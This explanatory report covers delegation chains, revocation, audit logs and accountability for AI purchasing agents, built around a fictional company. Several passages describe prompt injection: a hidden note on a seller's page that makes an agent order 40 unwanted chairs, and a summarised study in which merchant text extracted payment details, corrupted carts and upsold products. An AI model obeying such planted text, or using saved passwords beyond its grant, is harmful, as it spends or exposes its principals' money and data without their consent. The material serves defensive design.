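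*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, April 2026) adds signed receipts that show which issuer put each agent's name in the chain. It accompanies *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), which tries to make the "act" entry consistent across different kinds of token. The proposals from Liu, Prasad and McGuinness were all individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which carry no IETF endorsement. They overlap a good deal, and a haulier that supported one would not automatically support the others.

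Marlow's signing service enforces the company's rule that an employee must approve any purchase above 1,000 euros, but the freight firm's agent signs its own bookings and never contacts that service, so the service cannot enforce the rule on them. Reece would put the approval rule inside the grant, so that agents further down could tighten it but not remove it. The approval would have to cover the exact booking and work only once, and a haulier that did not understand the rule would have to refuse the booking.

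The haulier also has to consider whose goods are involved. The booking agent has valid grants from both Marlow and Brandt, and someone at Brandt might persuade it to redirect a lorry carrying Marlow's chairs. The agent is allowed to redirect lorries, but Brandt has no right to redirect this one. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reece proposes that the haulier check the agent's permissions and the customer's rights separately, and act only if both allow the request.

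### An agent in the middle that nobody can check

Suppose the freight firm is short of lorries, so its booking agent passes the job to a broker's agent. The broker's agent has no signing key and logs in to the haulier's website with a password the whole office shares. The haulier can verify the chain from Marlow as far as the freight firm, but nothing connects that chain to the broker's login.

The haulier could refuse the booking. It could also treat the broker as its customer and send the broker the bill, which is how subcontracting usually works. The haulier then doesn't need a chain back to Marlow, but Marlow's limit of 800 euros no longer binds the haulier. Or the freight firm could sign a statement that it chose the broker and will answer for the booking. This promise fills the gap, but its value depends on whether the freight firm is able and willing to keep it.

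An issuer could also leave the broker out of the list of names. When the "act" entries are unsigned, the haulier cannot tell whether someone removed a name to protect a business relationship or to hide an intruder. The write-up on splicing suggests replacing the missing step with a signed statement of the removal, which would at least show the haulier where the gap is.

A fully verifiable agent may still act outside the chain. If the booking agent holds Marlow's 800-euro grant and also has Marlow's saved password for the haulier's website, it can use the password and ignore the grant. Reece points out that a valid chain would then show what Marlow delegated, but not that the delegation governed the booking. Marlow would have to make sure the agent had no other way to access the site.

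Prompt injection in the middle of a chain is even harder to detect, because a hijacked booking agent still has its key and a valid grant. Reece treats misuse of properly held authority as outside the scope of delegation mechanisms. But attenuation limits the damage, because an attacker who controls the booking agent can make bookings of up to 800 euros on Thursday but cannot buy furniture.

### What a complete chain settles

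The refrigerated lorry cost 780 euros, which was within the limit, and every agent involved signed its grant. The haulier can prove that Marlow authorised the purchasing agent, that the purchasing agent authorised the booking agent, and that the booking agent made the booking. Even with these signatures, Marlow was billed for refrigeration that its office chairs did not need.

The purchasing agent may have described the goods badly, or the booking agent may have misread a good description. Someone may have planted an instruction on the depot's website, or the haulier may have listed the wrong lorry. The chain would look the same in all four cases because it records permissions, not the messages the agents exchanged about the job.

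It would help if the signed grant described the task, as the example record in Liu and colleagues' draft does with a short summary of the operation. Suspicion would move to the freight firm if the purchasing agent had signed a grant for "40 office chairs, no cooling needed", and to Marlow if it had signed one for "temperature-sensitive goods", although nobody would yet know why the model wrote that. Prasad and colleagues add an optional receipt in which an agent signs that it accepted responsibility for a step. With such a receipt, the freight firm could not plausibly deny receiving the job, but the receipt does not determine who pays.

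A chain can show a fault when somebody has exceeded a limit. If the booking agent had booked a lorry for 950 euros, the grant would show that it had no authority to do so and that the haulier should have refused. The purchasing agent's mistake with the two 15,000-euro grants is harder to catch, because each chain looks correct on its own. Somebody would have to compare the two, and the sellers, who each hold one, have no reason to do that.

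## Withdrawing a key or a permission

Suppose somebody at Marlow does compare the two 15,000-euro grants and wants to cancel one. The sub-agent already holds the signed grant, and Marlow can't invalidate the signature. Marlow has to tell every service that might accept the grant that it has been cancelled, or rely on the grant expiring soon.

*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) separates three things an organisation might need to withdraw: the key an issuer signs with, a single permission, and a link in a delegation chain that later permissions depend on. Its prototype handles expiry dates and key replacement, but the paper leaves the immediate withdrawal of permissions and delegation links to future work.

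### Lists, status checks and short lifetimes

| Method | Who has to do what | If the server is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Marlow tells the issuer, which adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list. The seller downloads the list every few hours or days. | The seller uses its last copy, which may be out of date. |
| Online status check | Marlow tells the issuer. The seller asks the issuer about this one certificate and may reuse the answer for a while. | Once any saved answer expires, the seller has to accept or refuse without one. |
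| Status list for tokens | The issuer changes one bit in a long published string. The seller downloads the string and looks up the position given in the token. | The seller uses its last copy. |
| Short-lived credential | The issuer refuses the next renewal. The seller checks only the expiry time. | Honest agents cannot renew, and stop working when their credentials expire. |

A status list for 100,000 tokens takes up only 12.5 kilobytes. It is also fairly private, because the issuer cannot tell which token the seller looked up. An online check reveals to the issuer which sellers Marlow is dealing with. Marlow's agent can avoid this by fetching a recent signed answer itself and attaching it to the order, a technique called stapling. But *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022) points out that nobody can trust the holder of a credential to pass on news of its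 revocation. The seller would therefore have to refuse any order without a recent answer attached.

When a seller cannot get a current status, it can "fail open" and accept the request or "fail closed" and refuse it. Browsers have generally failed open, because otherwise a fault at one issuer could make thousands of websites unreachable. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* cites Adam Langley's point that an attacker who intercepts a browser's connection can easily block the status check too. A thief using Marlow's key would find this harder, because the seller contacts the issuer over a separate connection, but could still try to overload the issuer's server. A sensible seller might fail open for a price check and closed for a 4,800-euro order.

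Short-lived credentials avoid this choice but need frequent renewal. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, describes the need for a lifetime short enough to limit misuse but long enough not to overburden the issuer. In a design on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, tokens expire after five minutes by default, and there is a limit on how often an agent can renew them. At that rate, an agent that ran all day would need 288 renewals, and 200 copies would need 57,600.

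*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a variant for agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a short message (a heartbeat) every 10 seconds, and each sub-agent must attach a recent one when it authenticates. A service needs only the parent's public key and an accurate clock to check the heartbeat. If Marlow shuts the parent down, every sub-agent loses access within about 40 seconds, even if the service is cut off from the issuer. However, sub-agents also lose access if a network fault stops heartbeats from arriving. The scheme also cannot stop a thief who has copied the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can keep producing heartbeats.

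### How long a misbehaving agent can act

Let D be the time Marlow takes to detect the problem and decide to revoke, L the lifetime of the agent's credential, and C the time for which sellers reuse an old status answer. Until Marlow decides, the agent can keep renewing, so it can act for the whole of D. After that, the issuer refuses to renew. The agent can continue only until its current credential expires or the sellers fetch a new status, whichever comes first. In the worst case, it acts for:

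D + min(L, C)

Suppose the agent makes two requests per second, Marlow takes 20 minutes to decide to withdraw its credential, and sellers reuse status answers for 10 minutes. With a 60-minute credential, the agent can act for 20 + 10 = 30 minutes and make 3,600 requests. With a five-minute credential, it can act for 20 + 5 = 25 minutes and make 3,000. The shorter lifetime prevents only 600 requests. If Marlow kept the 60-minute credential but detected the problem and decided within two minutes, the total would fall to 1,440.

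A short lifetime helps much more against a thief who has copied a token but cannot renew it. A five-minute token allows at most 600 requests, even if nobody notices the theft. A short lifetime also helps when the status server is down and sellers fail open. C then has no limit, so the 60-minute credential allows 80 minutes of misuse and 9,600 requests, while the five-minute one allows 3,000 requests.

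Published estimates tend to leave out D. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates that a 60-second delay in revocation, which hardly matters with a human user, permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls by a fast agent. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for the agent's request rate multiplied by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the time the revocation takes to spread. Both calculations start when somebody withdraws the authority, but the agent may have been misbehaving for hours by then.

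The number of requests is also a poor measure of the money at risk. At two orders per second, Marlow's agent could place four 4,800-euro orders in about two seconds, too fast for any revocation system to react. The signing service's limit of 20,000 euros a week caps that loss. Revocation protects the following week's money and anything the limit does not cover, such as confidential price lists.

D also matters for accountability because it depends largely on Marlow. If a seller phones at 10:00 to query a strange order and Marlow does not revoke the key until 16:00, Marlow could have prevented most of the orders in between.

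### What happened on the web

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. It became public on 7 April 2014, and every affected website then needed to fix its software, obtain a certificate for a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) could measure how long this took because all the websites had reason to start on the same day.

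Researchers found 107,712 certificates on popular websites whose keys attackers could have stolen through the Heartbleed bug. About three weeks later, the owners had replaced only 26.7% of them, and more than 87% were still unrevoked. When owners did replace a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so anyone with the stolen key could still impersonate the site. In 4.1% of these replacements, the new certificate used the same key as the old one, so replacing it gave no protection against a stolen key.

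People caused most of the delay. Revocations dropped every weekend, while 95% of issuers had signed a fresh list within the previous 24 hours. Marlow would probably do better with software that revokes keys automatically, but somebody still has to decide when to use it. That decision was easier with Heartbleed because everybody learned from the news when to act, but Marlow will get no such announcement if the agent starts buying the wrong chairs.

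A prompt revocation did not always help either. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found that issuers had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites presented. Checking for revocations was often slow and used a lot of bandwidth, and mobile browsers did not check at all. For most certificates, Chrome relied on a list that Google compiled and sent out. According to Netcraft, the list covered only the revocations Google considered most important.

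The web has since come to rely more on expiry. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules for website certificates, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, already offers certificates that last about six days. The forum's rules exempt issuers from having to revoke certificates that last seven days or less.

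Zhang and colleagues called for shorter lifetimes in 2014, when some of the exposed certificates were due to remain valid until 2020. But lifetimes that suit websites are still long for agents, because a thief making two requests per second could send more than a million in six days.

### Cancelling part of a chain

Suppose Marlow's furniture and stationery sub-agents use the same delivery agent. The furniture sub-agent lets it spend 800 euros per booking, and the stationery sub-agent 200. Marlow then withdraws the furniture grant. Software that cancels the whole branch below that grant would shut down the delivery agent, even though its authority to deliver stationery is still valid.

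Liu, Yu and Jiang propose withdrawing authority only from agents that have no other route back to the principal. If G is the network of grants, e is the withdrawn grant, and reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one unbroken route from the principal, the agents to cut off are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The withdrawal deactivates everyone who had a route before it and has none after it. The delivery agent still has its route through stationery, so it stays active.

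Software can also cancel too little. If the delivery agent has passed its furniture authority to a haulier's agent, a system that covers only Marlow's agents will miss the haulier's. The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals on workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In 320 of them, a shared agent still had authority from another source, and cancelling the whole branch cut it off every time. In 880, the withdrawal should have reached another operator's agents, and a system confined to one operator missed some of them every time. The researchers designed the workflows, so these counts do not show how common such cases are in practice.

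Withdrawing two grants at once can also go wrong if the software works out the effect of each withdrawal separately. Suppose Marlow cancels both of the delivery agent's grants. Each calculation finds the other grant still in place, so the delivery agent stays active. The software has to remove both grants before it works out which agents have lost their authority. In tests on randomly generated networks, separate calculations left at least one agent wrongly active in about 21% of cases.

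The rule assumes that any one grant is enough. If Marlow required approval from both departments, losing either approval should stop the delivery agent. Even when one grant is enough, the agent must stop using the authority it has lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would require an explicit switch to the remaining grant. The delivery agent's limit would then fall from 800 euros per booking to 200.

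News of a withdrawal also has to reach the services that check the chain, and *VERA* leaves that problem to others. In the prototype by Larsen and Moghaddam, Marlow would publish a new version of the grant, marked "revoked", and anyone checking a chain that includes the grant would reject the chain. In a local test, the new version reached all three servers in a median of 337 milliseconds. However, the servers do not synchronise with each other, so a haulier that reads a server Marlow forgot to update would still see a valid grant.

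Marlow might not want to wait for proof that an agent has gone wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) suggests that a security alert about one agent could trigger restrictions on the agents connected to it before anyone revokes a credential. That could shorten D considerably, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

### Replacing a key without losing its history

If a thief has copied the purchasing agent's key, Marlow needs a new key but wants to keep the agent's grants and its record with sellers. With certificates, a seller can file both keys under Marlow's name. In schemes where the key itself is the identity, the new key appears to belong to someone new. The thief might also use the stolen key to announce a "replacement" before Marlow does.

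Larsen and Moghaddam guard against this by choosing the next key in advance:

1. When Marlow sets up the agent's identity, it also generates the next key pair and publishes a fingerprint of the next public key.
2. To make the switch, Marlow marks the old key as replaced and uses the new key to sign a statement linking the two.
3. Sellers accept the new key only if it matches the fingerprint that Marlow published earlier.

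A thief who has only the current key cannot produce a replacement that matches. Marlow has to store the next key somewhere else, or the thief may get both. By default, sellers also continue to accept the old key for an hour while the news spreads, and at two requests per second the thief could send 7,200 requests in that time. (Whether sellers should honour older orders signed with the stolen key depends on records that show when Marlow's agent signed them.)

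### Stopping the agent itself

Shutting down an agent does not withdraw its credentials. Deochake describes a coding agent that has sent out 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. The agent begins writing insecure code, so the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep changing and deploying the software until their tokens expire.

Revoking a key does not stop the agent either. The purchasing agent's program would keep running, and it could still send emails or log in to a supplier's website with a saved password. Marlow has to end the program and find every other credential it could use.

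Revoking an agent's key and shutting the agent down may not stop an action it has already started. Suppose the agent reserves 40 chairs in the morning and instructs the seller to confirm the purchase at 18:00. At noon, Marlow revokes the key and shuts the agent down. If the seller's system checked the signature in the morning and does not check again, it will still ship the chairs. Zhu and Wang describe a similar case in which an operator gets confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but a message already waiting in another company's queue completes the action. They note that the cancel commands in MCP and Agent2Agent request a stop but do not guarantee one.

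One proposal is for each service to set up a "fence", a point after which it refuses to complete anything under the old authority, including work it has already accepted. Each service then signs a report of what it completed before the fence and what it stopped. The operator combines these reports and concludes that the old authority is finished, that it is still active, or that its status is unknown. If a seller offers no way to check, the status remains unknown however much time passes.

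In a small test the researchers designed themselves, a scheduled action went through late in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that withdrew authority centrally but had no fence. All four runs with a fence blocked it. Implementing a fence would be demanding for a furniture seller, but checking authority again just before shipping would provide much of the benefit.

Withdrawing a key or a permission does not reverse what the agent has already done. If the seller has delivered the chairs, Marlow has to return them under the seller's terms or pay for them.

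### Who may revoke, and how to contest it

Marlow is the obvious party to revoke its own keys and grants. In *VERA*, only the organisation that made a grant can sign its withdrawal, and the prototype rejected all 500 test attempts by anyone else. This prevents a competitor from shutting down Marlow's agents. But if the freight firm notices that an attacker has taken over the purchasing agent, it cannot cancel Marlow's grant. It can only refuse that agent's requests and warn Marlow.

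Any service can refuse an agent in this way, immediately and without permission, but this does not affect other services. When an issuer revokes a certificate, it affects every seller that checks that certificate. The issuer needs a way to recognise Marlow without the stolen signing key, or the thief could pose as Marlow and ask for the certificate back. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) also recommends that issuers keep the keys that control revocation records separate from their other keys.

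*VERA* and the heartbeat scheme give regulators no way to revoke a key or permission. To stop an agent, a regulator would have to order the operator or the issuer to act. If the operator is a shell company abroad, the regulator may be able to compel only the issuer. Giving the regulator its own revocation key would be faster, but anyone who stole or misused that key could halt thousands of honest businesses at once.

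A mistaken revocation is hard for an operator to contest without knowing the reason for it. Even among the revocations that Zhang and colleagues linked to Heartbleed, only 27.1% came with a reason code. With short-lived credentials, there may be no revocation to contest, because the issuer declines to renew and Marlow's orders begin to fail. Comodo reversed its decision in the "Stripe, Inc" case, but an operator cannot count on an issuer doing so.

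Revocation lists already include a "certificate hold" code for temporary suspension. An issuer could use it to suspend Marlow's certificate for a few hours on modest evidence, tell Marlow why, and require stronger evidence before revoking it permanently. Marlow would then lose an afternoon of orders to a false complaint. The issuer would still need to limit repeated complaints, or a competitor could keep Marlow suspended for weeks.

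## Records that outsiders can check

Marlow needs evidence to contest a revocation, and a seller needs evidence to contest an unpaid invoice. Both can point to the signed order for 40 chairs, which shows the text and which key signed it. But the signature does not show when the agent signed, whether Marlow had already cancelled the grant the agent was using, what anyone had asked the agent to do, or how many chairs, if any, the seller then shipped.

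Somebody usually has a record of each of these. Marlow has the instructions and the seller has the delivery note. But each keeps its records on its own computers and could edit them before showing them to anyone. An outsider needs a way to tell whether a record has changed since it was written, and preferably a second record of the same event from a party with different interests.

### A log built as a hash tree

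A hash tree combines the fingerprints of many records into a single fingerprint, called the root. Suppose a company runs a log with four records in it, and the chair order is the third. If H is the function that computes a fingerprint, the tree looks like this:

```
h1 = H(record 1)   h2 = H(record 2)   h3 = H(record 3)   h4 = H(record 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)                       h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
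```

The seller can check that the log contains the chair order as follows:

1. The log company signs the root, together with the time and the number of records, and publishes it.
2. It sends the seller a proof, which consists of h4 and h12.
3. The seller computes h3 from its own copy of the order, then h34 from h3 and h4, and then the root from h12 and h34.
4. If the result matches the published root, the order is in the log.

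The seller does not need to see any of the other records. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one fingerprint. For a log of about a million (2²⁰) records, the proof contains 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For about a billion records, it is 960 bytes.

The log company can also prove that it has only added records. When the log grows from four records to eight, the new root is H(old root, h5678), where h5678 combines the four new records. Anyone who has the old root can check this with one extra fingerprint. (Other sizes need a few more.)

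Changing the amount in the chair order from 4,800 to 4,900 euros changes h3, h34 and the root. Deleting the order also changes the root. Anyone who kept the earlier root can detect either change, but someone outside the company has to have kept it, because if Marlow ran the log and showed nobody the root, it could rebuild the whole tree undetected. A dishonest log company could also show the seller one root and an auditor another, so the two need to compare the roots they received.

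A hash tree preserves a false entry as reliably as a true one. If Marlow's software records that an employee approved the chairs when nobody did, the proof will still verify. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* (2026) quotes a similar scenario from guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026. In that scenario, an attacker tricks an agent with too many privileges into acting under a trusted identity, and the resulting logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

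The tree also cannot reveal a record that nobody added. Marlow's signing service could help by numbering its signatures consecutively, because an auditor who found 57 and 59 would know to ask for 58. Sellers could also refuse any order without a signed receipt from the log. A thief with a copy of Marlow's key would then have to log each order, and Marlow could watch the log for orders it did not place. That would give Marlow some of the protection that a cloud company gets from comparing incoming tokens with those it issued.

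### Signatures made close to a revocation

Suppose Marlow revokes the purchasing agent's key at 12:00 because someone has copied it. At 15:00, the thief signs an order and enters 11:55 as the creation time. The signature verifies, and the order appears to predate the revocation.

A trusted timestamp would expose this. When an order arrives, the seller sends a fingerprint of it to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement containing the fingerprint and the current time. The service never sees the order. A timestamp of 11:58 shows that the order existed by then, and the thief's order could not have that timestamp.

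The timestamp gives only the latest time at which somebody could have signed. To fix the earliest, the agent can include something in the order that nobody could have predicted, such as the log's newest root. If that root was new at time a and the timestamp gives time b, the signing time t must satisfy:

a ≤ t ≤ b

If Marlow revoked the key at time R, the signature came before the revocation when b < R and after it when a > R. If R falls between a and b, the evidence doesn't show which came first. A thief could include an old root to make the order look earlier, but the gap between a and b would be hours long. A seller could refuse any order with a gap of more than, say, two minutes.

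The revocation also needs a reliable timestamp. Otherwise, if Marlow regretted an order that its agent placed at 11:30, it could falsely claim to have withdrawn the key at 11:00. Even reliable timestamps cannot show who signed an order between the theft and the revocation. If the thief copied the key at 09:30, an order timestamped at 10:15 could have come from the thief or from Marlow's agent.

Timestamping every order adds a network round trip. The log company could instead get a timestamp for its root once a minute, which would cover every record in the tree but fix the time less precisely.

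### Separate records with a shared identifier

Logs and timestamps do not determine who should write the records. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and the service each record their own part. They note that a traditional log might include an entry such as "payment executed" without linking it to what the user wanted or who approved it.

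The user's records contain prompts and approvals. The agent's records cover its actions and any authority it passes on. The service records each request as it arrived, which may differ from what the agent reported. If Marlow's agent logged an order for 4,800 euros but sent one for 48,000, the seller's record would show the larger amount.

Every record has the same trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to it. For example, an employee's instruction to restock the office might be event 1. The chair order could then be event 2, with a reference to event 1, and the grant to the freight firm's agent could be event 3, with a reference to event 2. The agents send these identifiers with their requests, in an HTTP header or inside an access token. An auditor can later collect the records from all the companies and put them in order, so no central system has to monitor the work as it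 happens.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want a record of every change in an agent's authority, including new grants, approvals, revocations and expiry. Reading these records in order shows what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. An auditor with access to the delegation records could also catch the purchasing agent's two grants of 15,000 euros by adding them up.

*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) warns against merging everything into one record, although that would be simpler. A claim about a user's authority and a claim about an agent's identity need different checks and go out of date at different rates. If one record contains both, a recipient may appear to have verified more than it could.

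The architecture has two optional additions. With attestation, a record includes evidence of what software was running when somebody produced it, which helps show whether the record is authentic. With transparency logging, an outside service adds the record to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz would use SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) for this logging, an IETF design that began as a way to track products and software through supply chains. In SCITT, a party signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, whose receipt ties the statement to a position in its log. The receipt helps show whether the statement existed when its owner claims, and nobody can later deny that it existed. Since one transparency service might be dishonest or compromised, cautious companies could register their records with several and compare the results.

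Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the store of records separate from the agent because the agent is what the auditor is investigating. An agent that keeps its own records can produce useful monitoring data, but it cannot by itself give an outsider evidence that nobody can deny. If Marlow's purchasing agent could edit the store, an attacker who hijacked the agent could remove the planted instruction and leave only the order.

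### Finding the fault in a flight booking

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket, wants a refund, and cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

Three records could narrow it down: the user's prompt, the request the user's agent sent to the agency, and the airline's record of the request it received and the ticket it sold.

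| User's prompt | Request to the agency | Request the airline received | Ticket sold | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Business class | Business class | Business class | The user's own agent |
| Cheap | Cheap | Business class | Business class | The agency's agent |
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Business class | The airline's agent |

This works only if the records include the content of the requests. The draft's sample record of an action lists the agent, the user, the type of operation and the permissions in force, but has no field for details such as the fare. The records of a cheap booking and a business-class booking could therefore look identical. The details would have to come from a saved copy of the conversation between the agents, which the draft treats as a separate type of record.

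The parties' records may also conflict. Suppose the user's agent recorded a request for a cheap ticket, and the agency recorded a request for business class. A log would show that neither had edited its record since registering it, but one record could have been false from the start. A signed request would settle the dispute if the signature covered the body. If the agency claimed that no request for a cheap ticket arrived, the user would need the agency's signed reply to that request to prove otherwise.

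Even complete records may leave the first step unclear. A user who asks for a "cheap" flight might accept a discounted business-class fare, and nobody can settle that by comparing requests. (The proposed conversation records could include a model's written reasoning where the model exposes it, but whether such reasoning shows intent is a separate question.)

### Where the proposal stands

The September document is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and its field names are placeholders. The first version appeared in May 2026. That month, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to discuss whether a topic deserves a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason.

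A session took place in San Francisco at the IETF meeting of 14 to 20 November, and Flanagan mentions it among the meetings there on identifying agents. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and proposed charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. It is unclear whether the session led to a decision on forming a working group.

The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May called for an architecture, data formats for the records, extensions to existing protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. It excluded auditing policies, so companies or regulators would still have to decide what to record and for how long. Sweeney (2026), who is building a product for delegating credentials, objected on an IETF mailing list that many shopping sites have no OAuth server and recognise a customer only by a browser cookie.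 He asked for a receipt that would work on such sites too. The gap seems serious for Marlow, since a small furniture seller may well run that kind of site.

NIST has not settled what to record. After a conference session with NIST's Ryan Galluzzo, Biometric Update reported that the market still has to work out which evidence to require from agents and when.

### Storage and confidential prompts

The cost of storage depends mainly on how much of the model's context Marlow keeps. An agent that makes two requests per second makes 172,800 a day. At 2 kilobytes per record, that comes to about 126 gigabytes a year. If Marlow also saves the text the model was working on, at 100 kilobytes per request, the total is about 6.4 terabytes a year for one copy of the agent and more than a petabyte for 200 copies.

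Marlow could save money by keeping the full text only for purchases, but it could then lose the best evidence of what went wrong if an outsider planted an instruction on a product page. The agent may have read that page an hour before it ordered anything. A reasonable compromise might be to keep everything for a few weeks and then delete whatever did not lead to an order, though this would still fail if a complaint arrived after the deletion.

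Prompts can contain personal data, price limits and plans that Marlow would not want a supplier to read. Kühlewind and Birkholz would therefore let a company register only a fingerprint of a conversation and keep the text to itself. A fingerprint alone does not hide a short or predictable text, because a competitor could compute the fingerprints of "buy 1 chair", "buy 2 chairs" and so on until one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as it does in selective disclosure.

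Registration still reveals that something happened and when, and a shared trace identifier lets companies link an agent's activities across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. A company could also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code when a request leaves its network. Only that company would have a record of which agents the code stands for, so an outside investigator would need the company's cooperation to identify them.

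### Operators who keep their own evidence

Fingerprints leave the operator in control of the text. If Marlow deletes an embarrassing prompt, the log still contains its fingerprint, which proves a text existed, but nobody can recover the text from it. Marlow could also disclose the prompts that help its case and claim to have lost the others. How a court would treat a missing record depends partly on who has to prove what.

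The draft argues for a separate store, but it also lets one company fill several roles, so the program that runs the agent can also record it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this creates a risk of collusion, and would require either an independent recorder or registration with a transparency service.

They also describe an alternative in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. They note that this requires more trust in the operators than using an external store. It may still be adequate for a dispute between Marlow and the furniture seller, because the seller would already have Marlow's record from the morning of the order and would notice if a different version appeared later. The records would be much weaker evidence for a tax inspector who suspected that both companies had invented the sale.

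An external store helps most when the operator does not choose it. If Marlow picks and pays the recording company, the company has some reason to please Marlow. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record events, or with operators who collude across all the roles.

Even an honest external store can keep only what it receives. Marlow configures the software that sends prompts to the store, so it can leave some out, and the store has no other source. Marlow cannot filter the seller's record of the order, but that record starts when the request arrives and contains nothing about why the agent sent it.

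## What a signature shows about intent

Suppose Marlow does not yet make an employee approve large orders. An employee tells the purchasing agent to restock the office. While looking for supplies, the agent opens a furniture seller's product page where somebody has hidden a note to purchasing agents in white text on a white background. According to the note, trade customers must order 40 chairs this month to keep their discount. The agent orders 40 chairs for 4,800 euros, although nobody at Marlow wanted any. The order is within Marlow's limits, so the signing service signs it, and the seller's software finds nothing wrong.

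The seller can prove that Marlow's key signed the order. To conclude that Marlow meant to place it, the seller has to assume four more things:

1. The key was under Marlow's control.
2. The agent was acting on Marlow's instructions and nobody else's.
3. The agent understood those instructions.
4. The order does what it appears to do.

Marlow loses control of the key if a thief copies it. The planted sentence means the agent was following an outsider's instructions. Even without that sentence, the agent might have taken "restock" to include furniture when the employee meant paper and coffee. And an order can have effects that its text doesn't show. For example, the seller's product number for "office chair" might also sign the buyer up for 40 more every quarter.

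Secure hardware and access logs can provide evidence about who controlled the key. The signature provides no evidence about the other three assumptions, because Verify(pk, m, s) uses only the public key, the message and the signature. If each of the four assumptions held in 99% of the cases where the previous ones held, Marlow would have intended about 0.99⁴, or 96%, of its validly signed orders. But this average is weak evidence about any particular order, because an attacker can choose which seller to target and how much to spend.

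"Meant" also has a weaker sense than usual here. Someone who signs a purchase order has normally thought about that purchase, but when an autonomous agent places the order, perhaps nobody at Marlow has. So the seller can hope to show, at most, that Marlow wanted its agent to place orders of this kind.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Whoever planted the sentence had no authority to spend Marlow's money, but could write text for an agent that had that authority. Norm Hardy described an early case of this in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers use its compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same folder. A customer told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing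 records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

Hardy proposed that the customer hand over a permission with the file name, so that the compiler would use the customer's authority for the customer's files. This works when a program can tell who made each request, but a language model cannot reliably tell the employee's request from the seller's page.

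Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a scheme for agents that shop and pay on someone's behalf, had a similar weakness in its sample software. The shopping agent looked up payment methods by sending the wallet an email address, and the agent chose the address. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, played a dishonest merchant who controls only the text of product listings, and tried three attacks:

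| Aim of the attack | What the merchant's text contained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Get another customer's payment details | An instruction to look up a second account | 90% |
| Corrupt the cart | An instruction to, for example, add an item or raise a price | 56% |
| Sell a more expensive product | A claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued | 73.3% |

The researchers ran the unmodified sample software with its associated Gemini Flash-Lite models, making one attempt per trial and adding no defences. The first two figures come from 50 scenarios each, and the researchers had already refined the wording in earlier rounds against the same undefended software. The rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against an unprotected agent on one line of models, rather than what ordinary shoppers would experience.

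The attack that promotes a more expensive product is the most troubling because it contains no instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in a web page, but a shopping agent has to consider claims about stock to do its job. This attack worked on all 17 Google models tested. It succeeded 73.3% of the time against the newer Flash-Lite model, compared with 23.3% against its predecessor. However, it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other vendors, so resistance is possible. Marlow would have trouble choosing a resistant model, since neither the vendor nor the price reliably indicated which models were resistant.

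### A misunderstood instruction

Even without an attacker, the agent could order chairs because "restock the office" is vague. The employee meant consumables but didn't write that down. It isn't obvious that the agent would be making a mistake, since a new human assistant might make the same purchase.

Investigators would find it hard to establish afterwards whether the agent ordered chairs because of its instruction or because of a planted sentence. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. If Marlow runs the request again, an order for paper would not prove that something interfered the first time, and a second order for chairs would not prove that the instruction was at fault. The best evidence is probably a saved copy of the text the agent read, which would show whether it contained a planted sentence.

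### A goal the operator did not set

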